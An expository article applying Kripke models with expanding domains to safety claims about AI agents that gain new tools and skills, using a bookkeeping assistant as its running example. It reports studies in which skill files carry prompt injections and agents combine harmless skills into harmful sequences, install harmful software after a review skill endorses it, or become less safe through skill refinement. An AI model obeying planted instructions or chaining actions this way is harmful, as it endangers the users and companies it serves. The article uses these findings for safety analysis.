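# Kripke models with expanding domains for AI agents that acquire new actions

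## What "all actions are safe" means when an agent keeps gaining actions

A Kripke model with expanding domains is a mathematical structure for reasoning about a collection that can grow. It consists of stages, ordered by which can follow which, and each stage has its own list of the things that exist so far. Saul Kripke's *Semantical Analysis of Intuitionistic Logic I* (1965) introduced these models to interpret intuitionistic logic, which mathematicians had developed earlier in the century for reasoning from what one has proved. The structure also fits many AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through software tools, because these agents often acquire new actions after their developers have tested them. A developer who says that all of an agent's actions are safe is therefore making a claim about a list that may grow.

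An assistant that keeps the books for a small company might start on Monday with the ability to read invoices from a folder and draft emails for a person to send. On Tuesday it writes a short program that matches invoices to orders, and saves the program for reuse. On Wednesday an employee installs a currency-conversion tool. On Thursday the owner connects the company's bank account, which lets the assistant make payments. Here, an *action* is anything the agent can do, whether a single tool call, a stored procedure, or a sequence of these.

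Agents that gain actions by storing new procedures have become a research field. Developers call a stored procedure a *skill*, and *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys how libraries of skills change over time. A skill may be a piece of code, a page of written instructions, a package of files, a workflow graph or a small trained add-on to the model. In the systems the survey describes, an agent gathers evidence from its own runs, proposes a new skill, checks it and stores it. Later it can retrieve the skill, combine it with others, revise it or delete it. The survey covers 124 papers up to May 31, 2026, of which two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Shared registries now support libraries of hundreds or thousands of skills. The paper count measures research interest and is little evidence of how many agents in daily use write their own skills, but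 it does suggest that developers are aiming for this kind of growth.

Some of the systems that Li covers bear directly on safety. SkillClaw improves a shared library using the interactions of many users, so one user's agent can gain or lose abilities because of how other people used theirs. Another work, ClawSafety, showed that skill files can carry prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and that personal agents with wide privileges place high trust in these files. Testing the bookkeeping assistant as it was on Monday would not cover either possibility.

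### The fixed tool set

Formal work on agent safety usually begins by fixing the tool set. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on how to specify, check and enforce safety rules for agents, and offers definitions as a common vocabulary for them. It defines a plan as a finite sequence π = (a₁, …, aₙ) in which every aᵢ belongs to the agent's tool set T. A safety property is a formula φ of temporal logic, a language for statements about order in time, such as "authentication comes before data access". A plan satisfies φ if its execution trace does. These definitions take T as given. The survey allows plans of open-ended length, but their actions must still come from T.

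This is sensible for checking a single plan, because its steps use tools the agent already has, and gaining another tool tomorrow does not change what those steps did. It causes problems for claims about every plan. Suppose φ forbids customer data from leaving the company, and someone proves that every sequence of Monday's tools satisfies φ because the only things those tools send are drafts, which go to a person. By Thursday the assistant also has a payment tool, and it can make a payment with a customer's name in the reference field. The proof does not cover that payment because it considered only Monday's tools.

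One can redo the proof whenever the tool set changes, and that may be enough for an agent that gains a tool every few months. But if an agent writes skills as part of its ordinary work, someone would have to redo the proof constantly, and there would always be a period after the agent gains a skill when no proof covers it. The alternative is to make a claim that from the start also covers any actions the agent gains later, and then to be careful about what would establish it.

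### Three readings

Once the list can grow, "all actions are safe" can mean any of the following:

- *All present actions are safe now.* An auditor with the current list can work through it item by item.
- *All present actions will stay safe.* The list is the same, but the claim runs through everything that may happen to the agent afterwards. Reading an invoice is harmless on Monday. On Thursday, an invoice with planted instructions could lead the assistant to pay a thief, although nobody has touched the code of the reading tool.
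- *All actions, present or future, are safe.* This takes in the payment action as well, which did not exist when the auditor did the work.

If all actions present or future are safe, then the present ones will stay safe, and if they will stay safe, they are safe now. Neither implication holds in reverse. In the invoice example, the present actions are safe now but do not stay safe. If an agent's only tools are a clock and a calculator, its present actions will probably stay safe, but actions it gains later may not be safe, since the owner may still connect a bank account.

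A test report supports the claim that the agent's present actions are safe now. A customer who reads "all actions are safe" in a sales document could easily take it to cover actions the agent acquires later. No amount of testing on the current list supports that, because later actions are not on the list. Evidence for the wider claim has to come from whatever restricts new actions, such as a check that each one must pass before the agent can run it.

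### Reasoning from what one has established

Classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics textbooks, treats every statement as true or false, whether or not anyone knows which. "A or not A" therefore holds for every statement A, and this is called the law of excluded middle. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected this law as a general principle in 1908, and Arend Heyting published a formal system for the resulting logic in 1930.

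In intuitionistic logic, to assert a statement is to have established it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* explains that whoever asserts "A or B" must therefore have a proof of A or a proof of B. Asserting "A or not A" then means that someone has settled whether A is true. An intuitionist can still assert that any given whole number is prime or not prime, because one can look for divisors, and that a skill file either carries the auditor's signature or does not, because one can look at the file. But suppose the assistant wrote a skill a minute ago, and let A be the statement that this skill never sends data outside the company. Nobody has yet proved A or proved that A is false, so an intuitionist does not assert "A or not A".

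Intuitionistic logic does not add a third truth value between true and false. One can prove in it that "A or not A" is impossible to refute, but one cannot assert "A or not A" until someone has settled A. Every theorem of pure intuitionistic predicate logic is also a theorem of classical logic, so an engineer with no interest in intuitionism can still accept an intuitionistic proof. The drawback is that intuitionistic logic allows fewer inferences. For example, given a proof that the agent cannot be free of leaking actions, a classical logician concludes that some action leaks, but an intuitionist concludes this only once someone can produce such an action.

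Brouwer objected that mathematicians had taken the law of excluded middle from finite situations, where one can check every case, and extended it without justification to infinite collections. The case of agents is similar but not identical. An agent has finitely many tools and stored skills at any moment, so an auditor could in principle check them all, but it remains open which ones the agent will gain later.

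### Stages at which new things appear

Kripke turned this talk of establishing things into a structure one can draw. *Kripke's Modal Logic* (Antonelli, 2018) traces the idea to work on the logic of necessity and possibility, into which logicians could already translate intuitionistic logic. Each point of the structure is an "evidential situation", which consists of what one has proved so far. One situation leads to another if, for all one knows in the first, one may later gain enough information to reach the second. Whatever one has proved stays proved. To assert "not A" in a situation, one has to know that no later situation will bring a proof of A, so the mere lack of a proof so far is not enough.

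*Saul Kripke (1940–2022)* (Artemov, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) describes the points as possible stages of mathematical exploration, and notes that two of them are enough to make the law of excluded middle fail. For example, at the earlier stage nobody has proved that the new skill keeps data inside the company, and at the later stage somebody has. At the earlier stage one cannot assert the statement, because there is no proof yet, and one cannot assert its negation, because a proof comes later. Evert Beth's earlier, related semantics almost always produced infinite trees, as the paper points out. Kripke's models can often be finite, which helps anyone who wants to lay out an agent's possible developments and inspect them.

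For agents, the important feature is that a later stage may contain individuals that did not exist before. Bezhanishvili and Carai (2020), in *Temporal Interpretation of Intuitionistic Quantifiers*, observe that if the points are seen as states of knowledge ordered in time, "for all" means "for every object in the future", where the future includes the present, while "there is" means "for some object in the present". Applied to actions, "all actions are safe" takes the widest of the three readings, and "some action is unsafe" requires an example that the agent already has. This asymmetry suits safety work well, because a claim of safety should cover actions the agent has yet to gain, while a claim of danger should identify a specific action.

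### The definition

A Kripke model with expanding domains is a tuple (W, ≤, D, I). This version follows Bezhanishvili and Carai, with stages in place of their worlds and actions in place of their objects.

- W is a non-empty set of *stages*. A stage is a point in the agent's development, with the actions it has and the facts that someone has established about them.
- ≤ is a partial order on W. "w ≤ v" means that v is a *later stage* than w: the agent can get from w to v by acquiring actions, or people can get there by establishing facts. Each stage also counts as later than itself, later stages of later stages are later stages, and two different stages are never each later than the other.
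- D gives each stage w a non-empty set D(w), its *domain*, which contains the actions that the agent has at w. If w ≤ v, then D(w) ⊆ D(v): every action in the domain of w is also in the domain of v. This is the rule of *expanding domains*.
- I is the *interpretation*. For each stage w and each basic predicate P, such as "is safe", it gives the set I(w, P) of actions in D(w) that someone has established to be P. For a predicate that relates several actions, such as "runs before", it gives a set of pairs or longer lists. If w ≤ v, then I(w, P) ⊆ I(v, P). This is *heredity*: basic facts, once established, stay established.

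Kripke also chose one stage as the starting point and allowed two stages to each be later than the other, but neither difference matters here.

We can model the bookkeeping assistant with three stages. To keep the lists short, we leave out sequences and Wednesday's currency tool, and treat the bank connection and the matching skill as alternatives. We call an action "safe" if, on its own, it moves neither money nor data out of the company.

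| Stage | Domain | Actions established as safe |
|---|---|---|
| w₀, Monday | read, draft | read, draft |
| w₁, after writing the skill | read, draft, match | read, draft, match |
| w₂, after connecting the bank | read, draft, pay | read, draft |

Both w₁ and w₂ are later than w₀, but neither is later than the other, since the assistant reaches them by different routes. Their domains both contain Monday's domain, and their lists of safe actions both contain Monday's list, so the model obeys both rules. That "pay" is missing from the last list means only that nobody has established it as safe. The model would need a further fact to record that someone has shown a payment to be dangerous.

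With this notation the three readings become exact. At a stage w:

- all present actions are safe now if D(w) ⊆ I(w, Safe);
- all present actions will stay safe if D(w) ⊆ I(v, Safe) for every later stage v;
- all actions, present or future, are safe if D(v) ⊆ I(v, Safe) for every later stage v.

On Monday the assistant meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because of "pay" at w₂. In logicians' terms, w₀ does not *force* "all actions are safe", meaning that the claim does not count as established at that stage under Kripke's rules. At w₁ all three conditions hold, but only because the model contains nothing after w₁. Relying on that result means assuming that the assistant will never gain another action.

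Heredity means that if I(w, Safe) contains every action present at w, then I(v, Safe) contains those actions at any later stage v, so the difference between "safe now" and "will stay safe" disappears. But the planted invoice showed that the two can differ. The model avoids a contradiction by defining "safe" narrowly. Reading an invoice on its own still moves nothing out of the company on Thursday, and the theft makes the sequence of reading and then paying unsafe, which is a separate, new action. A looser predicate, one that an action could stop satisfying, would break heredity and could not serve as a basic predicate in this form.

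The definition also limits what one can name at a stage. *An Inadequacy in Kripke-Semantics for Intuitionistic Quantificational Logic* (Routley, 1978) gives a small model with an individual a that is present throughout and an individual b that appears only at the last stage. At that stage a has a property P, and b never does. If one may use the name "b" a stage early, "b is not P" counts as established there, because no later stage will show otherwise. The logic then lets one conclude that something is not P. But the domain at that stage contains only a, which becomes P at the next stage, so the conclusion fails, and a theorem of the logic fails with it. The usual fix, which Bezhanishvili and Carai build into their definitions, is to let names at a stage refer only to members of that stage's domain. Routley thought this hardly satisfactory, since an intuitionist may want to speak of individuals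 that arrive later. For an agent the restriction seems acceptable. It means that on Monday one cannot make a claim about the payment action by name, and can cover it only with a claim about all actions.

Philosophers have applied these models to the universe of sets, another collection that never seems to be complete. In 1977, Jonathan Lear proposed that what counts as a set changes as our concepts develop, that Kripke's stages capture this change, and that set theory should therefore use intuitionistic logic. *On Adopting Kripke Semantics in Set Theory* (Incurvati, 2008) shows that the last step does not follow if one keeps the standard axioms of set theory, because those axioms imply the law of excluded middle even under intuitionistic rules. So the growth of a collection does not by itself determine which logic applies to it. No published system appears to apply the semantics to an AI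 agent.

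## Deciding what counts as an action and what counts as a stage

The definition does not specify whether the bookkeeping assistant's matching skill is a new action or a rearrangement of old ones, whose list of actions a stage records, or whether the stages form a line. Whoever builds such a model for a real agent has to decide these things, and the decisions affect which safety claims the model establishes. Mistakes in them produce signs that one can check for.

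### Keystrokes, commands and tools

Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through the screen, are the clearest case of a fixed list of actions. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) uses 14 primitives, such as typing text, scrolling and left-clicking, for Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and the Chrome browser. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) routes almost everything through a single action, bash(c, δ), where c is a command to the operating system and δ is an optional time limit. The agent even clicks the mouse this way, by running a short Python program. Its only other actions are to wait, to answer and to stop. If the individuals of the model are the 14 primitives, or all possible values of c, every stage has the same domain. Writing a skill adds nothing to that domain, since the agent could already press the keys or issue the commands that the skill uses.

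If the modeller treats low-level operations such as left-clicks and commands as the individuals, the list is complete from the first day, and a filter could inspect everything the agent does in one place. But safety claims about such individuals are hard to use. Whether a left-click is safe depends on what is under the pointer. Commands are more specific, but a command that sends money through the bank's website fails on Monday, when the assistant has no login, and succeeds on Thursday, when it has one. If an auditor recorded the command as safe on Monday, heredity requires it to still be safe on Thursday, and it isn't. When a fact about an old action changes because the agent has gained something new, the modeller has probably chosen individuals at too low a level.

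A fixed list also hides changes in ability. Chen and colleagues gave four existing agents access to the command line and tested them on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. All four agents' scores fell, by 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A smaller model solved 38.8% of the tasks with mouse and keyboard, 18.4% when the command line was added, and 53.6% after training on both. The same commands were available before and after that training, so a Kripke model whose individuals are commands would show no new action.

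The modeller can instead take tools and skills as the individuals. *UltraCUA* (2025) defines a tool as an interface that wraps a sequence of primitive computer actions, and its pipeline collected hundreds of them. *CUA-Master* (2026) combines both levels by letting developers add tool calls to a fixed core of mouse, keyboard and shell actions. With tools as individuals, the domain grows, and a claim such as "the matching skill sends nothing outside the company" is specific enough to check. However, the agent may do something that isn't on the list of tools. If the assistant can issue arbitrary commands, the command line itself belongs in the domain, and the auditor will probably find that nobody can show it is safe.

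### Potential actions and useful ones

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, distinguish a large space A* of potential actions from the small set A of useful ones. In a video game, A* might contain every combination of mouse movements, key presses and eye movements in front of a webcam, while A contains the few that have an appreciable effect on the game. The set of useful actions a player knows grows as the player discovers more members of A. Halpern and colleagues leave A* out of their formal model because a beginner and an expert would describe it differently and a player's idea of it may change.

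There are far more possible actions if an action is a sequence of basic movements than if it is a single movement. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, treat a robot's action as such a sequence. If the robot has b basic movements to choose from in each time slice and an action lasts at most n slices, there are b + b² + … + bⁿ possible actions. With ten movements and five slices, that is 111,110 actions.

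Their idea of usefulness does not suit a safety model, though. Rong and colleagues call an action useless if it destroys the robot, leaves it out of control or changes nothing, so A excludes a manoeuvre that crashes a helicopter, which a safety model has to include. For the bookkeeping assistant, the domain should contain every action whose effects matter to the company, whether or not anyone wants them.

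One can also put present and future actions into a single space from the start. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, treat every action the agent has or might ever get as a point in a fixed vector space. At the start of each episode new actions may arrive, with a probability that can vary from episode to episode, and the agent's action set becomes the union of the old set and the new one. The agent sees the actions but not their positions in the space. Chandak and colleagues assume that actions close together in the space have similar effects. They then prove that the best policy using the actions available so far falls short of the best policy using all possible actions by at most

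γρεR / (1 − γ)².

Here ε measures the spacing of the available actions, ρ measures how fast effects can change with distance, R is the largest possible reward, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight given to later rewards. If new actions can come from every part of the space, the shortfall tends to zero as new actions accumulate.

A modeller can imitate an expanding domain with a constant domain and a predicate "acquired" that applies to more actions at later stages. "Every acquired action is safe" then holds under the same conditions as "all actions are safe" with expanding domains, although it is disputed whether one may quantify over all potential actions. The assumption that nearby actions have similar effects helps learning more than it helps safety. A payment to a supplier and a payment to a thief may differ by one digit of an account number, so evidence about one is little evidence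 about the other. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) similarly treats a new action, such as a new thumbnail picture, as an unseen combination of features that have each appeared before. This approach also has limits for safety, because familiar features can be harmful in combination, such as a customer's name in the reference field of a payment.

### Visible actions and permitted ones

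*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software layer that carries out an agent's requests. This runtime separates several things that a modeller might call "the agent's actions". It gives the language model a list of visible actions. It also has a table of callable tools, which can be longer because trusted workflows may call tools that the model does not see. A separate record of permissions determines which operations the agent may perform on which resources. Loading a skill, writing a new tool or discovering a remote service can lengthen the visible list, but does not by itself give the agent more authority over existing resources. The agent may receive rights over objects it creates, and the people who run the system can deliberately grant it more rights.

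Under this arrangement, the assistant's week can be modelled in two ways, depending on what the individuals are. If the individuals are visible actions, the domain grows on Tuesday, when the assistant gets the matching skill, and again on Thursday, when it gets the bank connection. If the individuals are permitted operations, such as "read from the invoice folder" or "pay from the company account", Tuesday's skill adds nothing to the domain because it only reads files the assistant could already read.

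Visible actions are the right individuals for predicting what the model will choose. Permitted operations are better for supporting a claim that nothing harmful can happen, because a hidden tool can still do damage. Zhang's deterministic tests, run on 33 tasks, found no unpermitted effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119. The tests cover only requests that pass through the runtime, which is not a secure sandbox. If the agent has permission to start an ordinary program, that program can act with all the rights of the user's account, so the domain has to include whatever the program can do.

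### When a skill changes under the same name

A modeller who treats skills as individuals also has to decide when two skills are the same. Li lists ten operations on skill libraries, which include refining, merging, splitting, pruning and rewriting skills as well as adding them. Suppose the auditor establishes that "match" is safe, and the assistant then refines it so that it emails a summary to each supplier. If "match" is still the same individual, a basic fact about it has stopped being true, which violates heredity. Identifying each skill by its exact contents avoids this, because the refined version is then a new action about which nobody has yet established anything. Zhang's runtime already stores the source code of each self-written tool with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. The drawback is that even a trivial edit creates a new action that someone has to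 check.

For some skills, the contents of the file are not enough to identify the skill. Li notes that different language models can use the same page of written instructions. They may act on it differently, so the individual should be the page together with the model that uses it. Similarly, a skill stored as a small trained add-on runs only on a compatible base model, and an auditor can test its behaviour but cannot read it as text.

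Pruning raises a different problem, because expanding domains do not let an action disappear. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (Pan, Liu et al., 2025) distinguishes four ways an action set can change: expansion, contraction, partial change and complete change. The paper notes that earlier work on learning had treated only expansion, and it tests its method on expansion, contraction and combinations of the two. A Kripke model can accommodate contraction if its domain contains every action the agent has acquired so far, including those it has since lost. "All actions are safe" then also covers deleted skills, which is cautious and does no harm. However, "Some action can restore the backup" remains established even after someone deletes the only tool that could do so.

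Actions that come and go regularly fit better into a constant domain. In *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each episode has its own set of available actions, but each action's effects stay the same throughout. This availability cannot be a basic predicate because it does not last.

### Whose list the stages record

An action may be new to one party and already known to another. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot with more than 20 degrees of freedom. Its designers can program a few actions by hand, such as walking on a level surface, but it makes sense to think of them as unaware of most of what the robot could do. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) consider the reverse case, in which an agent learns of new actions from an expert who knows them all. They assume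 the agent cannot perform an action it is unaware of, but admit in a footnote that it might lean on a button without knowing that the button matters.

The same history can therefore produce several models. Suppose the assistant writes its matching skill on Tuesday. On Thursday the owner connects the bank and tells the auditor, but the assistant loads new tools only when it restarts on Friday. The auditor opens the skill library the following Monday.

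| Day | Software permits | Assistant lists | Auditor knows of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | read, draft | read, draft | read, draft |
| Tuesday | read, draft, match | read, draft, match | read, draft |
| Thursday | read, draft, match, pay | read, draft, match | read, draft, pay |
| Friday | read, draft, match, pay | read, draft, match, pay | read, draft, pay |
| Next Monday | read, draft, match, pay | read, draft, match, pay | read, draft, match, pay |

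Each column satisfies the expanding-domain rule, but the assistant gains "match" before "pay" and the auditor learns of them in the opposite order. On Tuesday the auditor may have checked every action in the auditor's column while the assistant is already running one that nobody has checked. The assistant's column can mislead too, because on Thursday it lacks "pay" although a scheduled job could already make a payment.

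For safety claims, it is best to take the domain from what the software permits and the established facts from the auditor, which the definition of a stage allows. But the auditor may then not know which stage the agent has reached. On Wednesday the auditor is sure only that the agent has passed Monday's stage. If Monday's stage forces a universal claim, that is enough, because every later stage forces it too. If Tuesday's stage is the first to force it, the auditor has to confirm that the agent reached that stage before relying on the claim.

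### One line or several branches

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) model an agent's growing awareness as a single sequence of stages. The agent starts with a set S₀ of situations it is aware of, adds those it encounters, and never forgets any, so S₀ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₂ and so on. Its actions stay fixed. A single sequence is the right choice for the log of one agent's past, but it is usually too strong an assumption about the future, since some acquisitions may never happen.

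Two claims help test for this mistake: "if the assistant ever has the matching skill, it has bank access by then" and "if the assistant ever has bank access, it has the matching skill by then". On a line, the first stage must force at least one of them, because one acquisition comes no later than the other. In the three-stage model of the assistant, Monday's stage forces neither, because the assistant has only the skill on one branch and only bank access on the other. If a model orders two unrelated acquisitions, its stages probably need to branch.

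Branches can also meet again. If the company may end up with both the skill and the bank connection, w₁ and w₂ lead to a common later stage w₃ that has all four actions. Because "pay" is available at w₃, w₁ no longer forces "all actions are safe" unless someone establishes that paying is safe. The opposite mistake to leaving out w₃ is including stages the agent could never reach, such as one where it opens a bank account by itself even though the software prevents this. For "all actions are safe", this errs on the side of caution, because extra stages can only make the claim harder to establish.

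In Zhang's runtime, some branches are real. A user can save an agent's state as a checkpoint and start a second copy from it, after which the two copies may gain different tools. A user can also restore an old checkpoint, which is harder to model. Suppose the assistant has reached w₁, where the three-stage model forces "all actions are safe", and the owner then restores Monday's state. The assistant is back at w₀, and the branch to the bank is open again. If restoring is possible, the model needs another stage after w₁, from which the restored assistant can still connect to the bank.

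### Searching for actions one does not know of

In work that first appeared in 2010, Halpern and colleagues worked out when an agent can learn to act well despite not knowing all its actions. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. The decision maker ordinarily knows all the actions. In a Markov decision process with unawareness, it knows only some of them and has a special action, *explore* (a₀). Exploring leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action.

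The central quantity, D(j, t), is the probability that an exploration reveals a new action when j actions remain undiscovered and the previous t − 1 explorations in the same state have failed. D never decreases as j increases, but the effect of repeated failure depends on the task. When someone is looking for the power button on a new phone, each spot ruled out makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, so D rises with t. When someone is looking for a proof, each failure makes it more likely that there is none, so D falls with t. When the tests are random and the space is fixed, D does not change with t.

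Suppose one useful action is missing and D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The probability that the first n explorations all fail is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) = (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)),

which is more than one half for every n. Even an agent that explores forever has only an even chance of finding the action. It does not help to know that exactly one action is missing and what reward it brings. With D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1) the result is quite different. The probability of n failures is then 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero.

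In general, whether an algorithm can learn to play near-optimally depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …. If the sum is infinite, the URMAX algorithm learns to play near-optimally, meaning that its average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best attainable with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the sum is finite and no D(1, t) equals 1, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play when a missing action would raise the reward. If there is only one state, the condition applies to D(j, t) instead, where j is the actual number of missing actions.

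The probability of n failures is at most e raised to the power −(D(1, 1) + … + D(1, n)). URMAX therefore explores each state until this sum reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is a bound on the number of states and δ is the permitted probability of error. With 10 states, δ = 0.05 and a constant 1% chance of discovery, this takes 669 explorations per state. URMAX does not need to know how many actions there are. Learning takes polynomial time exactly when the sum over the first T explorations grows at least as fast as a multiple of ln T.

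Later researchers changed the source of new actions. Innes and Lascarides replaced chance discovery with an expert who points out a better action, if one exists, when the agent has done badly for a while. Their agent also converges to near-optimal behaviour. Rong and colleagues used the framework to let a humanoid robot discover its own ways of walking, some of them backwards. In Xu, Wilder and colleagues (2025), *Online Decision Making with Generative Action Sets*, the agent can create an action at any time, for a fixed penalty, and keeps it permanently. It faces a series of situations, such as patients' questions, and either reuses an imperfect old answer or accepts the penalty and creates a new one. Their algorithm's excess loss grows as T^(d/(d+2)), more slowly than the number of rounds T, when d numbers describe each situation, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate.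 *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) extends Q-learning, a standard learning method, with a mechanism that detects when the action set has expanded and adjusts to it.

### What a Kripke model leaves out

One can draw the search for a missing action as a Kripke model. After each failure there are two possible next stages, one with the new action and one with the same actions and one more recorded failure. The model is the same whether the probability of discovery, D(1, t), is 1/(t + 1)², 1/(t + 1) or a constant 1%, although the agent may well never find the action in the first case and finds it with probability 1 in the other two. All three cases force the same claims, because forcing depends only on which stages exist and what is established at them. The model changes only if a probability is zero, which removes a stage.

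A Kripke model also leaves out the harms and benefits of actions. It can show that "all actions are safe" is false because of the bank connection, but it cannot help decide whether the connection is worth its risk. It doesn't include the length of time between stages either, so it cannot show how long an unchecked skill was in use.

The model has no probabilities, so a universal safety claim must hold in a development with a one-in-a-million chance as well as in a likely one. If this is too cautious, the modeller can leave out unlikely stages and weaken the conclusion to match. When the omitted developments have a total probability of at most 1%, a claim that holds in the remaining model holds of the actual agent with a probability of at least 99%.

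Someone has to supply the 1% figure, which is hardest for acquisitions that nobody has thought of. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models a decision maker who knows that her understanding of the world may be incomplete. She makes her own guesses about the probability that each action will surprise her and about one overall value for being surprised, but she cannot describe what the surprise would be. An auditor who leaves out unforeseen acquisitions because they seem improbable relies on the same kind of guess.

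## Choosing safety predicates that later stages cannot overturn

Under heredity, a basic predicate must stay true once it becomes true. "Was written on Tuesday" meets this condition, but "is the newest version" stops being true at the next update. Whether "safe" qualifies depends on what the modeller means by it. If a model treats a fact as permanent and the agent's development overturns it, claims will remain established in the model after they have become false.

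"Has caused no harm so far" is easy to check, but it is a poor substitute for "safe" because it can become false at any time. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills, and exposed the agents to malicious material while they learned. All 21 stored unsafe skills. In a new session of harmless tasks, 19 retrieved such skills and 15 caused harm. An auditor who watched only that session would have seen no harm from the other six, even though they had also stored unsafe skills. Harm occurred at an average rate of 13.1%, compared with 1.5% when the agents had learned only from harmless material.

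### Actions that do harm only in combination

Suppose one skill lists the folders that hold salary records, and another makes a chosen folder readable by all staff. Listing folders changes nothing, and sharing a folder is ordinary office work, but an agent that does one after the other can expose everyone's salary. If "safe" means "never contributes to harm", an auditor might record the listing skill as safe in January and have to retract that in February, when the agent acquires the sharing skill.

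In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents make such connections. They built 150 cases in areas such as access control, device control and network configuration, each pairing a skill that only finds things with a skill that acts on what it is given. Nine language models ran every case five times in a sandbox with simulated effects. When the agent had both skills, a run counted as harmful only if the acting skill changed the target that the finding skill had discovered. No runs were harmful when the agent had only the finding skill, and 1.4% were harmful when it had only the acting skill. When it had both, 33.6% were harmful, although the task did not tell the agent to chain them in a harmful way. Spelling out the chain raised the figure only slightly, to 35.9%, so the agents mostly made the connection on their own.

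Harm rates varied widely around the average. With both skills available, Claude Opus 4.5 did no harm in any run, while DeepSeek-V4 did harm in 91.5% of them. GPT-5.4 did harm in 4.4% and GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, so a company could have made its agent much more dangerous by upgrading the model without changing the skills. Xie and colleagues chose pairs of skills that could do harm together, so these figures do not measure the share of all pairs that is dangerous.

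One skill can also influence the next by passing on an endorsement. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues gave five models 401 opportunities each to install something harmful. The models did so 1.1% of the time on average, but 83.9% of the time when a review skill had first produced an endorsement. Two models went from 0% to 100%, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 25%. A review skill that only writes a report can therefore lead to harmful installations, even though it looks like one of the safest skills an agent can have. An auditor should also be careful about where to record that an action is safe, because an agent that reads the record may take it as approval for something else.

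### Making sequences individuals

The usual repair, also used for the planted invoice, is to let "safe" cover only what an action does on its own and to treat each sequence of actions as a separate individual in the domain. Listing folders then remains safe in February, but the domain gains the unchecked sequence "list, then share", so that stage does not force "all actions are safe".

The drawback is the number of sequences to check. On Monday the bookkeeping assistant has two tools, which give 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences of up to three steps, counting single actions and allowing repeats. With the matching skill it has three tools and 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sequences. With the bank connection as well, it has four tools and 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 sequences. That last tool adds 45 sequences: the payment by itself, 7 sequences of two steps and 37 of three.

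In general, a new tool added to n existing ones brings

3n² + 5n + 3

new sequences of up to three steps. With 100 tools there are 1,010,100 such sequences, and the next tool adds 30,503. Allowing longer sequences makes matters much worse.

Small risks can add up over so many sequences. Xie and colleagues offer a rough formula: if N sequences have an average probability r of being carried out and doing harm, the probability that at least one does harm is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. With r at one in ten thousand, this probability is 0.4% for the small assistant's 45 new sequences and 95% for the large one's 30,503. The formula assumes the sequences are independent, which Xie and colleagues do not claim, but it shows why an auditor cannot dismiss sequences merely because each is unlikely to do harm.

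A limit of three steps is also arbitrary. Some harms need a fourth step, and two short sequences amount to a longer one if the first leaves a file that the second uses. Without a limit, even an agent with one tool has infinitely many sequences. The count also ignores inputs, although whether "read, then pay" is harmful may depend on the invoice. An auditor who marks that sequence as safe has to mean it is safe for every input the agent could give it.

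The modeller can shorten the list by leaving out sequences whose steps are unconnected. If each of 100 tools can pass something to at most five others, there are at most 100 + 500 + 2,500 = 3,100 sequences of up to three steps, instead of about a million. However, Xie and colleagues point out that two skills may be unconnected in one task and connected in another, for example when a reporting skill starts using file names that an indexing skill produced. A later stage may therefore overturn the predicate "cannot pass anything to" unless the software enforces the separation. A safety property that is preserved when actions are combined is better, where one exists, because an auditor then has to check only the single actions and a proof covers the sequences.

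### New contents under an old name

A tool can also change while its name stays the same. Treating each version as a separate individual preserves heredity, but approval then never carries over from one version to the next. The evidence suggests that this isn't too strict, even when most edits are small.

*SKILL-KD* (2026) describes how repeated changes to a library can overwrite useful skills, even when each change looks reasonable on its own. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-V*, measured how often a revision is worse than what it replaces. In their system, Skill-V, each skill has a version number and a contract stating when the skill applies and what behaviour should be observed if the agent follows the skill. The contract may be too loose if the agent meets it but fails the task, or too strict if the agent breaks it but succeeds. In either case, the system proposes a revision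 and compares it with the current version on stored records of earlier tasks. It saves the revision as a new version only if the revised contract's verdicts match the task outcomes at least as well as the current contract's on three measures.

Ma and colleagues tested the system with and without this comparison on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Without it, the system adopted 46 revisions, 9 of which were worse than the version they replaced on at least one measure, and the agent's success rate was 75.0%. With it, the system adopted 10 revisions, none of them worse on any measure, and the success rate was 95.3%. When the system only added skills, the rate was 68.8%, below the 73.4% of a library that never changed. A skill added after a failure goes into use immediately, before it has a testable contract, so in a Kripke model of this agent it would enter the domain with nothing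 established about it.

These figures measure task success, which a revision can improve while making an agent less safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) had five agents refine their skills on harmless tasks, without using harmful requests or safety labels to choose between versions. The agents got better at those tasks, but they also carried out more unsafe actions than before when they were then given harmful requests. An auditor should therefore not treat better results on every test as a reason to carry over "safe" to a new version, unless the tests included harmful requests.

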